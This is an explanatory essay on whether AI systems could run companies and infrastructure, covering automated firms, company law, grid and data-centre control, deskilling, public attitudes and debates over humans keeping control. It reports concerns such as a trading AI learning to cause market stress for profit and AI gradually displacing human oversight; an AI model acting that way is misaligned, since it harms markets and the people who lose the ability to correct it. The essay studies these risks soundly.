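A much more capable AI manager could change what a company is. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, Dwarkesh Patel imagines AI systems that can do almost anything a person can. He gives only a 25% chance that his picture is roughly right. He thinks most people focus on how clever one AI system might be and overlook what a company could do with millions of copies.

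Patel's example is Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can't follow the work of 200,000 employees. An AI chief executive could replace the company's 30,000 middle managers with copies of itself. The copies would review every piece of code and handle every negotiation, then pass what they had learned back to a central system that Patel calls "mega-Sundar". Because one good decision at the top could be worth billions, Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for that role alone. On this account, a company would use AI most intensively in the chief executive's job, so a human would be unlikely to keep that job.

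Patel also expects AI firms to evolve, because they could copy teams that work well and drop those that don't. A successful human company can't clone itself, since its skills and habits belong to particular people. He doesn't think one giant firm would necessarily take over the economy, because a firm's internal planning can lose touch with reality unless profits and losses correct it.

Patel expects copies to end the problem of employees who pursue their own aims or lack good judgement. But employees with different knowledge and motives also catch mistakes, and Project Vend is a small example of what happens without them. An engineer asked Claudius to fix a price in advance for a large quantity of onions. Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model, called the idea "brilliant". Both agents missed a 1958 US law that bans this kind of contract until a human colleague told them about it.

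The shareholders would be less able than they are now to notice such mistakes. Patel points out in a footnote that the AI managers would know almost everything about the company, while the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

### Firms with no human purpose

In *Ascended Economy?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines automation extending beyond the chief executive to a company's owners and customers. A company that makes batteries for electric cars replaces its inventor, workers and chief executive with machines, and each change raises profits. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, which now sells its batteries to the makers of trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. The economy keeps growing, but little of what it produces is for people.

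In Alexander's simple version, one company turns steel into mining robots and another uses mining robots to produce steel. They could trade with each other and expand indefinitely even if no person wanted either product.

He doubts that this would happen on purpose. People start the first companies to serve people, and later companies serve those companies, so he expects the chain of customers and shareholders to lead back to humans. A closed loop would also need land and energy. As long as people own these, they can refuse to trade them for things they don't want. The two companies could escape that limit only if they already owned what they needed or could take it.

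Alexander worries more about gradual drift. If a hundred companies stand between a mine and the people it ultimately serves, and each one slightly misreads what the next one wants, the mine could end up doing something nobody asked for. If each company preserved 99% of the original purpose, only about 37% would be left after a hundred steps. Real supply chains correct themselves because customers stop paying for things they can't use, but that correction depends on people still noticing the problem and doing much of the buying.

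### What company law allows

An economy like Alexander's would be much easier to create if companies could exist without people, but the law in most places makes that difficult. Most of the largest American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose General Corporation Law gives a board of directors final authority over a corporation and requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being. British law requires at least one human director.

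A board can still delegate most decisions, including to software. But Delaware's courts expect directors to make a good-faith effort to monitor the company, and directors who don't can be personally liable. So a corporation could let AI make decisions about prices, inventory or staffing on its own, but people would have to answer for the results.

The limited liability company, or LLC, is more flexible. Its founders write their own operating agreement, and its owners, called members, can be other companies. In 2014 the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that American law therefore made it possible for an LLC to have no human members. A founder could write an agreement that binds the company to follow a computer program's decisions, and then withdraw. Under Delaware law, an LLC with no members normally dissolves unless a new member joins within a set period, but two LLCs might avoid this by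 owning each other.

Other legal scholars disagree about whether this would work. Lynn LoPucki accepted that it could, but warned that criminals would find such companies useful because there would be nobody to punish. He expected states that compete for company registrations to be slow to ban them. Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading of the statutes. The dispute is still largely theoretical. Even if Bayern is right, an ownerless company would face practical obstacles. Banks, for example, generally have to identify a person who controls a company before opening an account for it.

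Andon Market doesn't settle whether AI systems can manage a company. The AI system Luna legally owns nothing, although the shop's website has described Luna as its "Owner" and the shop as San Francisco's first "AI-owned" boutique. Andon Labs holds the lease and employs the staff, with guaranteed pay, so that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI system's judgement alone.

A company that wants AI in charge can appoint human directors to approve whatever the AI proposes, which is much easier than removing its people. Korinek calls such directors a "human veneer". A court would probably examine how carefully they had monitored the company only after something had gone badly wrong.

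## Can AI systems run infrastructure?

Automatic equipment already makes most of the second-by-second decisions in power grids, waterworks and telephone networks. Most of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote and tested, with no AI involved. AI systems are now taking on some of the work that people still do, and in a few places they also choose the settings for the older equipment. Infrastructure operators put much tighter limits on what AI may do than other businesses do, because a bad decision on a power grid can black out a city within seconds, while a bad price can be changed the next day.

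### How infrastructure is controlled

Sensors on a power grid measure the voltage, the flow of power and the frequency of the current. Four layers of control use these measurements, each at its own speed.

| Layer | What happens | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Relays disconnect a faulty line or generator | A fraction of a second |
| Automatic control | Generators raise or lower their output to match demand | Seconds |
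| Operators | People in a control room deal with faults and, in an emergency, cut off customers | Minutes |
| Planning | Engineers schedule maintenance and new connections | Days to years |

Protection works independently of the other layers. A relay that detects a dangerous fault disconnects the line, regardless of commands from the automatic controller or the operators. Chemical plants and railways have similar safety systems.

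The Texas grid nearly collapsed on 15 February 2021. Record cold had driven demand to 69 gigawatts, more than the 67 expected in an extreme winter, according to Kroposki's presentation *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025). Many power plants had failed in the cold, and the grid's frequency fell because the remaining generators couldn't keep up. Operators ordered utilities to cut off customers, and the frequency recovered after four minutes and 23 seconds below a critical level. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, protection systems could have started disconnecting more power plants, possibly blacking out most of the state.

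AI can help with four kinds of work here:

- **Forecasting** demand, or how much power wind farms will produce.
- **Scheduling** maintenance and other planned work.
- **Fault finding**, such as picking out the important alarms from the hundreds that a storm can set off.
- **Direct control**, where the AI chooses settings and applies them.

In the first three, a person or a conventional program usually acts on the AI's output. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies, places language models mainly in office systems and simpler predictive models closer to the machinery.

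### Data-centre cooling

The best-known case of direct control is the cooling of Google's data centres. The company's AI laboratory, DeepMind (2016), reported that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a live test. At that stage the AI only gave advice, and operators checked each recommendation and carried it out. They found this so laborious that they asked whether the AI could make the changes without them.

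By 2018 it could. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe the process:

1. Every five minutes, the AI receives readings from thousands of sensors.
2. It predicts how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature.
3. It discards any action that would break the operators' safety limits or that it isn't confident about, then picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use.
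4. The data centre's own control system checks that action against a separate set of limits before applying it.

Operators no longer approve each action, but they can switch the AI off at any time, and the older rule-based controls then take over. Google also limited the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used to save the most energy. The savings still grew from 12% to about 30% over nine months.

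*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) recounts criticism of the 40% figure: Google's claim wasn't peer reviewed, and outsiders couldn't reproduce it. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer test of a similar system, at a university and in a building with shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and an ordinary rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days, so both faced similar weather. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

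Those savings are well below Google's, but these buildings were harder to control because their need for cooling changed as people came and went. The AI could avoid settings that it predicted would push temperatures or flows outside their limits, but it couldn't guarantee that they would stay within them, so the buildings' own safety checks remained important.

According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the evidence from commercial buildings comes from two live experiments, not a broad rollout. Newer results from data centres include savings of 14% to 21% at one working site in 2025. But Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that companies measure such savings in different ways, and that one site's result may be a poor guide to another's.

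Eight years after Google handed over control, most data-centre operators would still refuse to. Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (2026) asked 613 respondents what they would allow a properly trained AI system to do:

| Task | Would allow it |
|---|---|
| Analyse sensor data and alarms | 71% |
| Predict when equipment needs maintenance | 65% |
| Control equipment settings, such as cooling temperatures | 31% |
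| Change how equipment is configured | 16% |

Support for letting AI control settings had fallen from 35% a year earlier. Uptime Institute suspects that operators are reacting to reports of AI errors in offices, since few have tried AI built for data centres, and those who have rarely publish their results. If so, the figures measure operators' trust in AI more than how well such systems work.

### Power grids

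Grid operators use AI mostly to prepare decisions that people then make. CAISO, which runs California's grid and coordinates reliability across much of the western United States, receives more than 500 requests a day to take generators out of service and 200 for transmission equipment. Approving the wrong combination could leave a region short of power.

In July 2025, CAISO's staff were testing four AI agents one at a time because they knew AI can make things up, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The system is now in daily use. Each night, it reviews more than 500 of the next day's outage requests in under eight minutes, according to Khuhro's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. It checks how they would affect the grid and the power market, compares them with past requests and flags anything unusual. In the morning, human reviewers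 see the evidence and make the decisions.

Khuhro works for OATI, the company that built the system, and gives no error rate. He says reviewing the requests takes about 40 hours of analysts' time a day, or less than three and a half minutes for each of the 700 requests. At that pace, analysts may already be approving many requests without much study. If the AI flags the risky ones accurately, they can spend longer on those, but they may have little reason to examine closely any that it misses.

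AI also helps plan the grid. The operator PJM, which serves 67 million people in the eastern United States, uses a Google tool called HyperQ to review applications to connect new power plants and flag sections that need closer attention. PJM (2026) expected the tool to shorten its studies of these applications, but in August it was still evaluating the tool's effect, according to *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026).

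Utilities are adopting AI faster for forecasting and planning than for real-time control. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that they make only limited use of it to control the grid autonomously, because of security, regulation and the risk of failure. Khuhro reports that researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory are designing AI agents that propose an action and have a conventional program calculate its effect on the grid. This check can reduce the risk of failure by catching an action that would overload a line, provided the AI has given the program accurate data.

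### Automated trading

Financial markets have delegated far more to software than grids have. Programs buy and sell shares in millionths of a second, so nobody can approve each trade. Most of the failures so far involved conventional programs, so they are better evidence about speed and delegation than about AI's judgement.

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by about 9% and recovered most of the loss within minutes. US regulators traced the "flash crash" partly to a program that one investment company was using to sell $4.1 billion of futures contracts, which are bets on the future level of the market. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other firms' programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the first program sold faster. Researchers still dispute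 how much each firm contributed.

A simple rule at the futures exchange then automatically paused trading for five seconds. The pause was enough to stop prices falling before anyone had time to work out what was happening, and prices soon began to recover.

US exchanges have since added more of these "circuit breakers". If a share's price reaches the edge of a set range and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 index halts the whole market for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020. But on 24 August 2015 the rules triggered nearly 1,300 halts, and traders struggled to price funds whose underlying shares had stopped trading.

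Circuit breakers don't protect a firm from its own software. In August 2012, Knight Capital installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth began sending out huge numbers of unwanted orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Staff had received automatic emails about an error before the market opened but didn't act on them. Engineers trying to stop the orders made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. They had the authority to intervene but didn't understand the fault well enough to fix it.

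AI could create new problems in financial markets. In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that firms using similar AI models might all trade the same way in a crisis. It also said that a trading system could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause it.

A market can stop for 15 minutes with tolerable losses, and a data centre can return to its old cooling rules. Operators can't pause a power grid in the same way, because cutting off the supply is the harm they are trying to prevent. Speed alone therefore doesn't explain why firms delegate trading so much more readily than control of the grid.

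### What slows delegation

Rare failures can outweigh the savings from AI. If AI saved a data centre $100,000 a year on cooling, one extra $1 million outage every ten years would cancel the benefit. Of 77 operators who told Uptime Institute the cost of their worst recent outage, 19% put it above $1 million.

Old equipment makes AI harder to install. CISA points out that many industrial sites have machines with little computing power and no standard data format. Utilities keep such machines for decades, so they may wait to add AI until they replace them.

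A system that keeps learning is hard to certify. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling system every day on the latest data, so an inspector who approved Monday's version would have no guarantee about Tuesday's. Engineers can freeze the system after approval, but its predictions may then become less accurate as the equipment ages. Inspectors could instead certify only the fixed limits on the AI's actions, which works if those limits rule out every dangerous action.

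Liability gives plant managers another reason to wait, because they may get most of the blame for an explosion but little credit for a lower electricity bill. A failure might involve the AI's developer, the supplier that built it into a controller, the contractor that installed it and the utility that set its limits. CISA advises all of them to agree on their roles in advance, but says people are ultimately responsible for physical safety.

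The need for a fallback also makes the economic case for full automation weaker than a comparison of the AI's price with an operator's wage would suggest. A firm that has to keep enough trained staff to run a plant by hand can't save their wages by automating it, so the AI has to pay for itself through lower energy use, fewer breakdowns or faster decisions, as it can in cooling.

### What security agencies and regulators ask for

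The guidance that CISA and agencies from six allied countries published in December 2025 is the most detailed official advice on using AI in operational technology, meaning computers that monitor or control physical equipment. Its main recommendations are:

- Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".
- Operators should limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is involved in the decision.
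- If the AI's performance falls below a set level, control should return to conventional automation or to people.
- Equipment should send data out to the AI, so that the AI needs no permanent connection into the control network.
- Suppliers should disclose any AI in their products, and operators should be able to turn it off.

The agencies' guidance is voluntary, but it would still make a cautious manager hesitate to copy Google, whose AI changes settings every five minutes without approval. The agencies acknowledge that with active control, a problem can get worse before operators notice it. Human approval is therefore most useful for slow decisions, and fast ones need automatic limits.

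Some binding rules already apply to AI in infrastructure. North America's reliability standards require grid operators to have certified people in real-time control positions, and they set security requirements for control systems whether or not those systems contain AI. The European Union's AI Act classes AI used as a safety component in electricity, gas, water or road traffic as high-risk. None of these rules bans AI control, but the certification requirement reserves some work for people even if AI could do it better.

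### When operators stop practising

A manual fallback is useful only if someone can still operate it. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation takes away the routine work that keeps operators in practice, but still leaves them to handle emergencies. If an AI system dealt with 48 of the 50 faults reported to a control room in a year, the operators would handle only two, probably the most unusual ones.

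Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades. In 2014, the NASA researcher Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots could mostly still read the instruments and handle the controls. They had more trouble tracking the plane's position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. The study was small, but an operator would need these skills most when an AI system went wrong. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying seemed to retain them better.

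The newest measurements come from medicine, where AI helps doctors spot growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months after. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

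A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
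|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change in either group from before AI to after it. But with only 13 doctors, they couldn't rule out a loss of a few percentage points. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of six beginners, suggests that training with AI may even help them.

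Together these results suggest that skill loss is a risk but not inevitable. They probably understate the risk for infrastructure, because the doctors still did every examination themselves while the AI pointed things out. An operator who only watches an AI system run a plant gets far less practice. CISA recommends training staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as separate sensors or the sound and vibration of a machine. Simulator drills can also preserve skills, but a utility has to pay for them, whereas routine work provided practice at no extra cost.

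Sometimes the fallback can be another machine. Google's data center cooling returns to its old rules when the AI stops, and those rules don't deteriorate without practice as human skills do. But engineers still have to update them as the equipment changes, and may neglect to if the AI hasn't failed for years.

Only people can fix some infrastructure failures. In December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews restored power within about six hours by driving to the substations and closing the switches by hand. The control centres still weren't fully working two months later, so the crews had to keep operating switches manually. A company that had automated this work and let its crews go would have had nobody to send.

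## Would people want most work automated, and could they refuse?

One premise of the argument about losing control is that people will find it attractive to let AI systems do most economic tasks. "Attractive" could mean that automation is profitable for a firm, that it is better for society, or that the people it affects want it.

Suppose a call centre pays 50 people $40,000 a year each, and an AI system could do their work for $1 million a year. The firm would save $1 million a year by automating. If all 50 workers found new jobs at $30,000, they would lose $500,000 a year in total. Society would still be $500,000 a year better off, but the workers might well oppose the change because nobody compensates them. If half of them never worked again, the workers would lose $1.25 million a year. The firm would still profit, but society would be worse off overall unless the workers valued their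 extra free time highly.

### The case for automation and the case against

The main argument for automating work is that people could have more while doing less. Christiano accepts this even though he worries about where automation leads. He thinks that if machines can do everything people do, inventing work to keep people busy would be senseless, and refusing machine labour would reduce welfare even more. Refusing can also lead to more injuries. If driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, as Waymo's record suggests, then protecting drivers' jobs means accepting more crashes.

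This argument assumes that ordinary people share in what the machines produce. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can buy a coffee today mainly because they earn money by doing useful work. Workers have received about 60% of US output for over a century. If AI did the work, that money would go to the owners of AI unless governments redistributed it. A government could replace lost wages with regular payments, but it would struggle more to replace the bargaining power that workers lose once the economy can run without them.

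Some people also value work for itself. In 2026 the pope issued an encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, which urged employers to protect jobs and "the irreplaceable role of the individual" when they adopt AI, according to Law360's *Popes Warning Raises Prospect Of AI Faith Friction At Work* (2026). Valuing work for itself is a weaker reason to object to automation than losing income, because people can do demanding and worthwhile things without pay, as parents and many retired people do. But a job also lets people see that others need what they do, which a hobby may not.

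Finally, many people think a human should make certain decisions, such as sentencing a prisoner, however good AI becomes. Surveys give some idea of how much work people would reserve for humans, for these or other reasons.

### What workers want

The most detailed evidence comes from a Stanford study, *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), in which Shao, Zope and colleagues surveyed 1,500 US workers in 104 occupations about 844 tasks that people do on computers. Workers rated only tasks they knew well. They first considered how much they enjoyed each task and whether automating it might threaten their job. Then they imagined an AI system that could do the whole task and answered the question "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 ("not at all") through 3 ("moderately") to 5 ("entirely").

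For 46.1% of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude towards automating them. Workers felt strongly about few tasks. They were keen to hand over only the 7% that averaged 4 or more, and just 6% averaged 2 or less.

In 69% of the ratings of 3 or more, workers said automation would free up time for more valuable work. That reason wouldn't apply if AI took over the more valuable work too, so it's a poor guide to how people would feel about automating most of the economy. Workers in arts, design and media were the least willing, and their average rating was positive for only 17.1% of tasks. One wanted help with repetitive work but "no content creation".

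Workers also wanted more human involvement than AI experts thought technically necessary on 47.5% of tasks. Shao and colleagues asked the experts to rate how much human involvement each task needed, on a five-point scale from AI working alone to continuous human involvement.

These answers date from early 2025, and workers who have since used better AI agents may feel differently. The survey also recruited workers online, partly through sites that pay people to do tasks, and left out physical work. The question doesn't mention pay, and someone who would gladly hand over expense reports at the same salary might refuse if their salary fell.

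### What the public wants

The public seems more willing to automate other people's jobs. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 US adults about 940 occupations, according to *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, from the school's AI Institute. Each person rated a sample of occupations twice, first for current AI and then for an imagined AI that does the job better than people and costs less. Respondents supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI and 58% with the imagined AI.

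For the other 42% of occupations, people were ambivalent or opposed even when the AI was better and cheaper, according to *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026). People found automation morally repugnant in about 12%, including clergy, childcare workers, funeral directors, athletes and artists. A blog post about the study, *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), gives a total of 23,570 ratings, or only about 25 per occupation, so the result for any single occupation is rough.

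The 58% figure is the closest thing to direct evidence that people would want most work automated, but occupations differ greatly in size, so 58% of occupations could be much more or less than 58% of jobs. The survey also didn't ask people about automating their own occupation. Riley himself warns that people may be less comfortable once automation happens.

Reserving the jobs that people most want to protect would do little to keep humans in control of the economy. Clergy and childcare workers don't decide where investment goes or what factories make. Transportation planners make decisions that direct other people's work, but respondents thought it morally acceptable to automate their job. If governments followed this survey, people would keep many of the most personal jobs, and AI systems would do much of the planning.

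Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes another study, which found more stubborn opposition. Most Americans who opposed AI said they wouldn't change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. This doesn't contradict Friis and Riley, because it covers only opponents of AI. People who say nothing would change their minds might also give in if refusing AI meant paying more for a service.

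Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, in a survey of 2,140 people by AP-NORC, a polling partnership, from 24 to 28 September 2026. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) answered "too quickly". About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China.

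People could rate every aim in this poll as important, so the poll doesn't show what they would give up for human control. Someone who wants to slow AI down may still object if that means more expensive healthcare or lower economic growth.

### Why firms may automate anyway

Managers, not workers or voters, usually decide whether a firm adopts AI, and the companies that sell AI choose which tasks to build it for. Shao and colleagues matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks in their survey. The average number of start-ups per task was about the same whether or not workers wanted the task automated. Customers can object by shopping elsewhere, but they often can't tell whether a person or an AI system did the work.

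Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures that could drive adoption whatever people want. The first is competition, which Growiec thinks could push human chief executives out of their jobs. This pressure depends on AI making better or faster decisions than people. The agents in Andon Labs' trials, most of which lost money, would put little pressure on a competing shopkeeper.

The second pressure is that AI labour is easy to copy. Investors have a reason to prefer firms that rely on AI, since a firm that can copy its best buyer or manager can expand faster than one that has to train people for years.

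Governments add a third pressure by taxing and regulating human labour more heavily than AI. If a worker would do a job for $40,000, but taxes and other obligations raise the employer's cost to $52,000, the firm saves $7,000 by using an AI system that costs $45,000. Automation can therefore be profitable even when human labour would cost society less.

The European Union has rules on high-risk AI, and California can bar driverless cars from its freeways, so Kulveit and colleagues' January 2025 claim that AI operated in a "regulatory vacuum" is now too strong. But these safety rules don't remove the tax advantage.

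The fourth pressure is falling investment in human skill. If people expect AI to do translation, fewer students will train as translators, and firms will stop paying to train them. After some years, customers may have to use AI because there aren't enough translators left. This could happen even if AI turned out to be a poor translator. Wages for the remaining translators would then rise and attract new ones, but training them would take years.

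### Two firms that would both rather hold back

Competition can push firms into a situation none of them wants. For example, two competing firms, A and B, might each have to decide whether to keep human decision makers or delegate to AI. The table shows their annual profits in millions of dollars.

| | B keeps people | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 4, B earns 14 |
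| **A delegates** | A earns 14, B earns 4 | A earns 8, B earns 8 |

If B keeps people, A earns 14 by delegating and 10 by keeping people. If B delegates, A earns 8 by delegating and 4 by keeping people. A therefore earns more by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both delegate and earn 8 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had kept people. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

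A promise to hold back from delegating doesn't solve the problem, because each firm still earns 4 more by delegating, whatever the other firm does. A penalty above 4 does solve it, because each firm then earns more by keeping people. With a penalty of 5, for example, a firm that delegates alone earns 9, when it would have earned 10 by keeping people. A firm that delegates alongside its competitor earns 3, when it would have earned 4. If regulators caught only half of the firms that broke the rule, the penalty would have to be above 8.

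The firms might also hold back without a penalty if they expected to compete for many years and could see each other's choices. The first to delegate would gain 4 in the first year, but once the other followed, both would earn 2 less each year than before. Such restraint is harder to maintain among hundreds of firms, especially when new ones can start without human managers.

The example shows that delegation can be bad for firms, but not that it is bad for society. When both firms delegate, their combined profit falls from 20 to 16. If profit falls because they cut prices, their customers may gain more than the firms lose. Ordinary price competition often works this way, and governments encourage it. Any argument for the penalty therefore has to be based on harm to other people, such as lost jobs or weaker human control.

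The dilemma would also disappear if both firms earned 12 when both delegated, because both would then be glad to delegate. Some automation is probably like this, and in those cases the conflict is between the firms and everyone else.

### Could people refuse?

One way to refuse would be to stop companies from building the most capable systems in the first place. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, argues that governments should block AI that is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, because that combination would let it replace people wholesale. He proposes four measures:

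- Developers would have to report how much compute they use.
- Governments would cap the compute for training a system and for running it.
- Developers of systems that combine all three properties would be strictly liable for harm.
- The most capable systems would need extensive guarantees of safety and control before release.

Aguirre would allow what he calls Tool AI, which could be very capable but would lack at least one of the three properties. He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies make the specialised chips.

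Better algorithms get more out of the same compute, so governments would have to keep lowering the cap for it to remain effective. Firms could also connect several limited tools into a system that plans and acts as a whole, as Carlsmith suggested they might do with a chief executive's work. Aguirre wants people to oversee such combinations, but firms would still have their current incentive to drop the oversight. His plan would probably slow automation more reliably than it would stop it.

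People have refused or limited profitable technologies before. Friis and Riley mention genetically modified crops, nuclear power and embryonic stem cell research, all of which met public resistance. But a refusal can be partial. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while neighbouring France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power. Germany could close them because it had other sources of electricity. A country might similarly do without AI in its courts or schools, but refusing AI in every industry would be far more expensive.

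Aguirre's own examples include limits on nuclear weapons and on bioengineering humans. Those limits are more international, but few ordinary businesses wanted either technology, while almost every business has some use for cheap labour.

Workers could create the political pressure to refuse automation. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that rapid job losses could unite labour movements across borders behind an international ban on frontier AI research. Small businesses that feared ruin might join them. But Sterri and Skjelbred think this would work only if automation came as a sudden shock. If it came slowly, some workers would find new jobs, others would blame themselves for not keeping their skills up to date, and governments would make small concessions.

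They therefore conclude that people who want a ban might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose policies that soften its effects. They admit that this is ethically dubious. Mass unemployment could also bring authoritarian governments to power, which would make international agreement harder. And workers might not trust a campaign that had helped put them out of work.

Workers have the most bargaining power before AI can replace them, but their strongest reason to use it comes afterwards. Laid-off workers could still vote and protest, but they couldn't stop production by striking. AI might also become dangerous before it caused mass unemployment. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will pay for more capable AI only if earlier versions make money, so widespread automation should come before dangerous AI. That is plausible but far from certain, because investors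 can fund a company for years in the hope of later profits.

### Competition between countries

A national law can stop the two firms in the example from delegating only if it applies to both. If A's government imposes a penalty of 5 for delegating and B is abroad, B delegates and earns 14, while A keeps its people and earns 4. A's government could restrict imports from B, but A would still be at a disadvantage in other markets.

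Governments face a similar dilemma over building AI. *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, lists four ways a race to build AGI could end. The countries or companies could stop, by agreement or because someone forced them to. One could win and stop the others. They could destroy each other's ability to continue. Or several could build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at about the same time. Aguirre thinks that without an agreement the race will end either in catastrophic conflict or with AI in control.

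President Donald Trump has cited the same rivalry as a reason not to slow down, because he fears that China would gain an advantage. This is a serious objection to one country halting AI development alone, but a weaker one to rules about who makes decisions in civilian life, since a country could develop advanced AI for defence and still require human judges.

The cost of such rules would depend on which work they covered. If they reduced a country's growth from 5% to 2% a year, its economy would be 44% smaller after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and the country might struggle to defend itself. If they reduced growth from 5% to 4.9%, the economy would be about 2% smaller. A country could probably afford to reserve courts and company boards for people, but it probably couldn't afford to reserve all factory and office work for them.

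Christiano similarly thinks a society would lose much less welfare by regulating whose values guide the machines than by refusing to let them work, and that people are more likely to coordinate on such regulation. But people would have to be able to tell whether the regulation was working, and he expects direct human management to become less practical as machines do more.

### The dispute among AI company leaders

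In November 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies argued in public about how much authority people should hand over to AI. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. She also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

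Without naming Anthropic, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*). He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

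Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but hard to apply to an economy where AI does most of the work. Designing a drug is a paid task, and so is deciding which diseases a company should work on. Thousands of decisions like the second shape a society much as a government does. A country whose ministers and judges were all human could therefore still lose much of its control over the direction of its economy.

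His rivals' statements are no more specific. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since having to prove safeguards could delay a release. But the two principles limit what AI can do, and a firm could still hand all its decisions to a system that stayed within them.

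All these companies sell AI that does people's work, so they have a commercial reason to promise human control without restricting sales. Some people in the industry also doubt that refusal is possible. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" that AI will take increasing control of companies and governments. He said in a lecture that people in the industry don't all think this would be good, but they "share the intuition that it is inevitable" (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). An unnamed employee of a large AI company, quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026), said of rule by AI, "It's not my preferred outcome", but saw no alternative.

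Ball urges people to reject that consensus. The belief could be self-fulfilling, because voters and politicians who think refusal is hopeless have little reason to support the laws that would make it possible. Amodei says that some uses of AI may need to slow down or stop so that people have time to adapt to job losses, and that it may make sense to limit how far AI can build more powerful AI on its own.

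## How much has been handed over, and when might most of it be?

Whether it is too late to refuse automation depends partly on how much work people have already handed to AI. A quarter of American firms now use AI, but that count includes a shop whose owner only asked a chatbot to edit one email last week. Unlike data on AI use, data on how much work people delegate to it are scarce, and most come from companies that sell AI.

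### How many firms use AI?

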